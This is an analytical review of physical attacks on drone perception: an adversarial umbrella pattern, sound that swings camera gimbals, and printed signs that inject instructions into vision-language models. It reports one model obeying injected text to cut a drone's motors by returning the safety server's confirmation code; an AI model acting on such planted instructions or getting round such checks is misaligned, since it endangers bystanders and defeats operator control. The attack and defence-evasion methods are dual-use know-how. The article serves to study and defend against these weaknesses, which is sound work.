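The DJI Mini 4 Pro came within net-gun range in six of ten flights. Its following distance fell by at least half in three flights, and it never got close enough to hit. A fixed pattern should produce roughly this result, since it can only pull the drone part of the way.

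The recording of one of these attacks is perhaps the best single piece of evidence in the study, because it shows the changed image causing a dangerous movement in a product whose software the attackers had never seen. On the remote controller's screen, the tracking box shrinks to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flies forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5 metres per second, and its height drops to 5.3 metres. In a separate demonstration, the attackers shot the drone with a net gun once it had come close.

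The DJI Neo came within half a metre in six flights out of ten. It follows from only about 2 metres away, so the attack had to pull it a much shorter distance. Even so, the box would have to shrink to a quarter of the person's height for the drone to settle at half a metre, which is hard to achieve with a fixed pattern.

Momentum may have carried the drones the rest of the way. Xie and colleagues observed that the Neo and the HoverAir rushed after the seemingly distant target, and suspect that these light drones lack the checks on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro has. A drone flying at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop, so if it started 2 metres away, it could easily overshoot the point where the box returns to its normal size.

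The HoverAir X1 came within half a metre in eight flights out of ten, the highest rate of the three drones. The trade site DroneXL points out that this model has no obstacle sensors, so only its tracking camera could have detected an impending collision. The study counts this distance as a "crash", but in the HoverAir demonstration the person holding the umbrella struck the drone with it, so some of the flights counted as crashes may have needed similar action to end in a collision.

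Ten flights are too few to estimate the rates precisely. The HoverAir and the Neo differ by only two flights, and a drone that crashes in one flight out of five on average would still complete ten flights without crashing about 11% of the time. The distances are also approximate, because an observer walked beside the drone and judged its horizontal position from markers on the ground. This method is accurate enough for a distance of 9 metres but rather rough for half a metre.

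To check whether the pattern caused the approach, the team repeated the test ten times with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted. One of the failed patterns also had much the same mix of bright and dark areas as the successful one. It is therefore unlikely that the umbrella's brightness, or the fact that it hid the person, was enough to attract the drones.

The tests on the commercial drones did not include an ordinary picture of a person as a control, and neither did the flights by Hanfeld and colleagues. The successful pattern looks like a standing person, and on recorded video a photograph misled MixFormer slightly more often than the fixed pattern did (46.3% against 42.0%). If a photograph worked as well on the commercial drones, the weakness would be much easier to exploit, and it would have more to do with trackers mistaking a picture for a person than with adversarial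 patterns.

### Whether bystanders would notice

Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States about how suspicious the attack would look. They showed a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a day without rain. Of the 200, 116 didn't notice the umbrella, 65 noticed it but paid it little attention, and 19 found it interesting. When asked directly, 158 saw nothing abnormal in using an umbrella without rain.

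The participants then compared the FlyTrap umbrella with eight ordinary ones from shops. It tied for third in the vote for most eye-catching, with about 13% of the votes. Ten people chose it as the most suspicious, and three thought someone might use it for something illegal.

The survey is decent evidence that the umbrella can pass for an ordinary one in a crowd. But it didn't show anyone aiming an umbrella at a drone, which looks odder than carrying one. It also left out the most important observer, the drone's operator, who could see the tracking box shrink on the controller's screen and the drone speed up. At 5 metres per second, a Mini 4 Pro covers 12 metres in 2.4 seconds, so its operator would have little time to react.

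### Checking whether the box makes sense

As in the attacks on DroNet, an ordinary fault detector has little evidence that an attack is happening. Several defences instead check whether the tracker's output is consistent with other features of the image or with the preceding frames. Xie and colleagues tested one defence from each of three types.

PercepGuard uses a small network to classify the tracked object from the shape and movement of the tracker's last ten boxes, and raises an alarm if the result isn't a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with an object detector's, and checks whether a pose estimator, which locates a person's joints, finds a body that moves plausibly. VisionGuard monitors the vehicle's own motion for sudden changes, without using the image.

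The researchers then adapted the attack to each defence. Against PercepGuard, they made the false box keep the proportions of a standing person. Against VOGUES, the pattern also had to mislead the detector and the pose estimator, so that all the programs agreed. These are the average alarm rates over the four trackers:

| What the camera filmed | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
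| Person with a plain umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| Unadapted attack | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack adapted to the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard clearly failed. It caught the original attack in most cases, but hardly reacted once the box had the right shape.

Xie and colleagues count the VOGUES result as a success for the attack, because a plain umbrella causes even more alarms and a usable defence has to tolerate umbrellas. Yet an alarm rate of 52% is hardly stealthy, and whether false alarms matter depends on how the drone responds. If it stopped moving closer until the view was clear again, a false alarm would cause a few seconds of poor footage. The result also comes from a reconstruction of VOGUES, because its makers hadn't released one of its networks and Xie's team had to train a replacement.

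VisionGuard raised no alarm during the attack at any setting, even those at which it raised alarms in normal flight. This small test used a simulated drone and one attack sequence of about 13 seconds, and the researchers set the points the drone flew to. A real Mini 4 Pro diving at a person might well look less smooth.

Adapting the attack did little to weaken it. Against MixFormer, the score on recorded video fell from 78.7% to 76.8% for the version that evades PercepGuard and to 69.4% for the one aimed at VOGUES. Against the AlexNet version of SiamRPN, the score rose from 35.6% to 51.1% and 41.4%, respectively. An extra restriction shouldn't make an attack stronger, so the original search had probably not found the best pattern for that tracker. None of the adapted patterns was tested on a commercial drone, and making them requires the weights of the additional networks as well as the tracker's.

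Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training or mathematically guaranteed defense designed for trackers. They also reject cleaning the image before tracking, because the method they cite is too slow for a drone. CMDN and AADN, the cleaning methods described earlier, are much faster, but their published tests used digital changes rather than printed patterns.

DroneXL suggests checking the camera against GPS, motion sensors or a depth sensor, and doubts that a simple software update would be enough. A depth sensor would be the most direct remedy, since it measures the distance to the target, which the drone otherwise infers from the box. GPS and motion sensors can't do that alone, because they measure the drone's position, not the target's.

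They could still support a plausibility check. The Mini 4 Pro in the recorded attack was moving at about 5.6 metres per second, so a real person would have to run away at about 20 kilometres per hour to stay out of its reach. The drone's height could provide another check. On level ground, a drone 5 metres up that sees its target 45° below the horizon is about 7 metres away from it, whatever the size of the box. The study tested neither check. The height check would be harder to get around than the speed check, because the umbrella is actually where the camera sees it.

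### Police drones, stalkers and the makers' replies

The same weakness affects any drone that judges distance by the box, whoever is flying it. Xie and colleagues note that US police departments already use drones that follow people, and that border agencies use small drones. Someone fleeing the police could bring such a drone down, keep it and study it for further weaknesses. But people also use following drones to stalk others, and a victim who captured one might be able to identify the pilot from its flight records. In *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*, Magill (2026) quotes Qi Alfred Chen, one of the team's leaders, who calls the discovery "a double-edged sword". Chen hopes it will lead to products for people harassed by drones.

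The experiments support the second use somewhat better than the first, because they involved consumer drones at short range. Even so, the victim would need to know that the drone was following automatically, since the umbrella does nothing against a pilot steering by hand. The victim would also be drawing a fast-moving aircraft towards themselves, with no guarantee that it would stop.

Police drones may be harder targets. The study mentions one Skydio model with a zoom lens that can read a number plate from about 250 metres. If an umbrella halved the following distance of a drone that far away, the drone would still be 125 metres from an attacker with a net gun. Xie nevertheless argues, in the university's press release, that operators should reconsider using such drones in public or for law enforcement if they are this easy to take over.

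The team told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness before publishing. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), an article on Military.com, reports that DJI confirmed receiving the findings but declined to comment on the uses described, "as our products are not intended for military purposes". The article includes no reply from HoverAir, and DJI's statement doesn't mention a fix. A fix would protect every drone of the same model, whether the police or a stalker is flying it.

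## Diverting a drone with sound or written signs

Attacks on a drone's vision don't always need a computed pattern like the one on Xie and colleagues' umbrella. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to swing a drone's camera until the tracker attached to the wrong person. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs with ordinary words on AI models that choose where a drone lands or which car it follows.

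### How sound turns the camera

Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the view steady while the aircraft tilts. A gyroscope measures the camera's rotation. If it registers a turn to the left, the motors turn the camera back to the right.

The gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating mass, and rotation changes how that mass moves. Sound of the right pitch also shakes the mass, so the gyroscope registers a rotation that isn't happening, and the motors turn a steady camera to correct for it. The sound alone would only rock the camera back and forth, so Li and colleagues monitor the swing and adjust the timing of the sound to make the movement add up in one direction.

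Trackers are designed for targets that move only a little between frames. Suppose the target is 600 pixels from the left edge of the frame and another person is at 700. The camera swings right, and by the next frame everything has shifted 80 pixels to the left. The target is now at 520 and the other person at 620. A tracker that searches for its target near 600 switches to the other person, and it may well keep following them after the sound stops.

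At twice the frame rate, the shift would be only 40 pixels per frame. The target would be at 560 and the other person at 660, so the tracker would choose correctly. In Li and colleagues' simulations, raising the frame rate from 30 to 60 frames per second made the attack less successful.

A Siamese tracker also compares appearance, but after a sudden swing its penalty on large jumps favours the wrong person.

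The attacker doesn't need the tracker's weights or the drone's video, but does need an identical gimbal to measure in advance, sensors that locate the drone and both people, and a live reading of the camera's direction. A computer runs a substitute tracker and plans the next swing several times a second. The attacker must also walk close to the target or get someone else to do so.

### Simulated attacks on five trackers

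Li and colleagues simulated the gimbals of two commercial drones, a high-end and a mid-range model, whose names they withhold at the maker's request. They measured the high-end gimbal's response to sound in full and the mid-range gimbal's only in part, then moved the simulated cameras to match those measurements. Each case had 108 trials, half with pedestrians and half with vehicles.

A trial counts as a switch if the box covers the centre of the wrong target for at least ten frames in a row and stays there to the end. "Disabled" also includes trials in which the tracker lost both targets. The last column shows how often strong, gusty wind disabled the tracker without an attack:

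| Tracker | Switched, high-end | Disabled, high-end | Switched, mid-range | Disabled, mid-range | Disabled by wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 59.3% | 94.4% | 55.6% | 96.3% | 75% |
| UCMCTrack | 68.5% | 92.6% | 61.1% | 87.0% | 6% |
| KCF | 70.3% | 94.4% | 72.2% | 87.5% | 17.6% |
| SiamRPN | 83.3% | 88.9% | 90.2% | 93.1% | 0% |
| DaSiamRPN | 92.6% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 100% | 0% |

The paper gives overall rates of 75.0% for switches and 93.6% for disabled tracking, although the rows above average 93.2% for disabled tracking. *Poster*, an earlier version by Li, Brewington and colleagues, gave 80.6% and 96.1%.

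The high disabled rates for SORT are weak evidence of the attack's effect, because wind alone made SORT fail in three out of four trials. Its target switches are better evidence, because it never switched targets with wind alone.

SORT and UCMCTrack, which match targets mainly by their motion, switched least often. The two deep-learning trackers that compare appearance, SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN, switched most. Li and colleagues suggest that recognising a person's appearance helps such a tracker find the other person instead of drifting into the background. DaSiamRPN did worst, even though it is designed to resist similar-looking distractors.

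These rates come from tests in which the substitute tracker was the same type as the one under attack, so they apply to an attacker who has guessed the type correctly. When Li and colleagues used a motion-based substitute against an appearance-based tracker, or the reverse, the attack transferred poorly. The attack also caused fewer switches when the drone tracked pedestrians from 20 metres up instead of 10, because the tracker lost everyone more often.

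### Trials on a real drone

The physical trials used the high-end drone and two pedestrians about 3 metres apart. On the bench, Li and colleagues ran the same five trackers, first with a sound-producing device attached to the gimbal and then with a speaker that didn't touch it. In flight, they attacked the drone's own closed tracker, again with a device on the gimbal. Each tracker had ten trials per set-up:

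| Set-up | Trials | Switched | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench, attached device | 50 | 39 | 49 |
| Bench, separate speaker | 50 | 42 | 48 |
| In flight, attached device | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 110 | 87 (79.1%) | 105 (95.5%) |

The overall figures therefore mostly describe a drone standing on a platform. In flight, the tracker switched targets in six trials, lost its target in two and kept it in two. Because there were only ten flight trials, these results are compatible with a true switching rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

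Even so, the flight trials are good evidence that sound can mislead a commercial tracker whose software the attacker has never seen. They are weaker evidence about the drone's path, because the drone hovered about 5 metres up and the study reports which person the tracker's box covered, not whether the drone then followed that person.

Range is the biggest obstacle to using this attack. The separate speaker stood about 10 centimetres below the gimbal. Sound pressure in open air is inversely proportional to distance, so the same speaker would have about a fiftieth of the effect at 5 metres. Li and colleagues cite other acoustic attacks at up to 7.6 metres and suggest that special emitters or lasers could reach beyond 100 metres, but they tested neither against a flying drone.

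A device attached to the drone avoids the problem of range, but someone has to install it, perhaps while posing as a maintenance technician. Anyone with that much access could sabotage the drone in simpler ways, though few of those ways would make it follow a chosen person.

Li and colleagues call the attack stealthy, but successful simulated attacks turned the camera by up to about 30° on average, which an operator watching the video could easily notice. The study didn't test whether the operator would suspect an attack or blame the wind.

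### Protecting the gimbal

Soundproofing the gyroscope would address the cause, but it adds weight and cost, and loud enough sound might still get through. Sensor makers could also vary the timing of the gyroscope's samples, which would make the false signal harder to control. Neither change is practical for most drones already in use.

A software check could compare the gyroscope's readings with visual odometry. The two normally agree, but under attack the images show the camera's actual movement while the gyroscope's readings include a rotation that never happened. Li and colleagues consider the check promising because it needs no new hardware, but they didn't test it, and an attacker might try to mislead the visual estimate as well.

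After an alarm, the software could limit how fast the gimbal turns, a measure that lowered the attack's success rate. The drone could also hover or land. Li and colleagues say that detectors such as *MARS*, which predict how the whole aircraft should move, are harder to adapt to gimbals because friction and complex control rules make a gimbal's motion hard to model.

### When a drone reads signs

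A vision-language model takes an image and a written request (a prompt) and answers in text. The survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards such models for drones that carry out spoken or written commands. Unlike DroNet, a vision-language model can answer a question its designers never trained it on, such as which of two roofs is safer for an emergency landing.

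The model can do this partly because it can read words in an image, which also makes it vulnerable. It processes those words together with the operator's prompt, and nothing in the image shows who wrote them or whether they can be trusted. A sign can therefore influence the answer as if it were part of the instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack that slips unauthorised instructions into a language model's input.

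Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the drone's task and prompt and can test signs on the same model, but has no access to its weights. They used another language model to suggest wording and an automatic search to choose colours that worked across many views. The wording mattered most. On the landing task with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time, and optimising the colours as well raised the rate to 72.8%.

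The tests covered two drone tasks, both using simulated images. In the first, the vision-language model chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof. The second uses CloudTrack, a system that finds and follows objects from a description. One network proposes candidate cars, and the vision-language model checks whether any of them is the police car the operator wants. The attacker writes the police department's name on an ordinary car.

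These are the success rates on images that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs. InternVL is a smaller model with openly available weights:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL often chose wrongly on the landing task even without a sign, so the attack added only about 30 percentage points. UC Santa Cruz's press release *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) and the paper's introduction both give a figure of 95.5% for aerial tracking, but the highest CloudTrack result in the paper's tables is 92.5%.

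The CloudTrack result is less surprising than the landing result, because a false police marking might fool a person too and is more a disguise than a command. On the landing task, the model did not act on evidence it had already identified. In one example, GPT-4o described the other roof as looking empty but still chose the roof with a sign marking it as safe.

### Which sign tests involved flight

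Only the landing task had a closed-loop test, and the drone flew in a simulator. It had to choose between a clear roof and one covered with debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. With a sign labeling the debris-covered roof as safe, it went there in 92% of runs. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, and all of them used the same two roofs and the same approach path. CloudTrack never controlled a drone in these tests.

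The physical tests used a small robot car with another vehicle parked in front of it. Burbano and colleagues printed their signs and photographed them with the car's camera in different positions and light. With a sign on the parked vehicle, GPT-4o output the command to drive on in 87.8% of cases, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3% with a sign and 17.4% without. This supports the idea that printed words still affect a model when captured by a real camera, but a drone views a sign from further away, from above and while moving.

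*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that requires less knowledge. It assumes that the attacker doesn't know the user's request and can't test signs on the deployed system. The paper reports success rates above 80% with a camera on a ground vehicle, but doesn't report any drone flights.

### Why the drone can't just ignore writing

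Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, placed printed notes on the table in front of a robot arm and asked three models to plan its next move. The attack succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. When its explanation mentioned the note, GPT-4o followed it 76.7% of the time and Qwen3-VL 20.7%.

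Notes made to look like orders from an operator or a safety system often worked, but those made to look like ordinary labels never did. Burbano and colleagues' landing sign worked even though it was only a label, possibly because the drone had to decide which roof was safe, whereas the arm's operator had already specified where each object should go. If so, a precise command gives some protection, but nobody can give one during an emergency landing.

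Covering all text in the image before the model saw it stopped every attack on the arm. Adding an instruction to ignore written text cut the attacks' success rate to 0.3% for Gemini but only to 6.7% for GPT-4o. Both defences could cause problems for a machine that needs to read. In slides from 2026, Burbano and colleagues point out that vehicles have to obey stop signs and that software cannot easily tell a legitimate sign from a false one.

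Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tried to block misleading signs without losing the useful ones. Their defence separates reading a sign from deciding whether to act on it. They report that, in tests that included emergency landings, it preserved more than 95% of helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. Six existing defences lost many of the helpful signs.

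Another approach is to limit what the model can make the aircraft do. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a server that checks a language model's commands. In one test, the model received inserted instructions to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The server blocked the climb. But one model, Grok 4.20 with its reasoning switched off, cut the motors in all ten trials by sending back the confirmation code that the server had given it. The aircraft was on the ground with its motors disarmed, so nothing moved. Such limits wouldn't prevent a landing on the wrong roof, because both roofs may lie within the permitted area.

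### How these attacks differ from pixel attacks

Unlike the attacks on DroNet, attacks with sound or signs require neither the network's weights nor access to the video link. An attacker using sound has to know how the particular gimbal responds and where everyone is standing, while one using a sign has to know the drone's task and which model it runs. Signs are much easier to set up than sound attacks.

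Burbano and colleagues also computed a conventional adversarial patch for the landing task, using the weights of a third model, LLaVA. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. Their signs succeeded more often and required less knowledge of the model, but they were tested on different models, so the comparison is rough.

Adversarial training, which barely helped DroNet, usually covers only small changes to each pixel, so a network that resists all such changes could still fail under a sound or sign attack. Under a sound attack, every frame is a real picture of the scene, and the tracker fails because the view has moved too far since the previous frame. A sign completely changes the part of the image it covers, and the model reads it correctly.

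Training on sudden camera swings or on misleading signs would match these attacks more closely. Burbano and colleagues leave such training to future work, and Li and colleagues didn't try it on their trackers. UCMCTrack, which corrects for camera movement, still switched targets in more than 60% of simulated trials.
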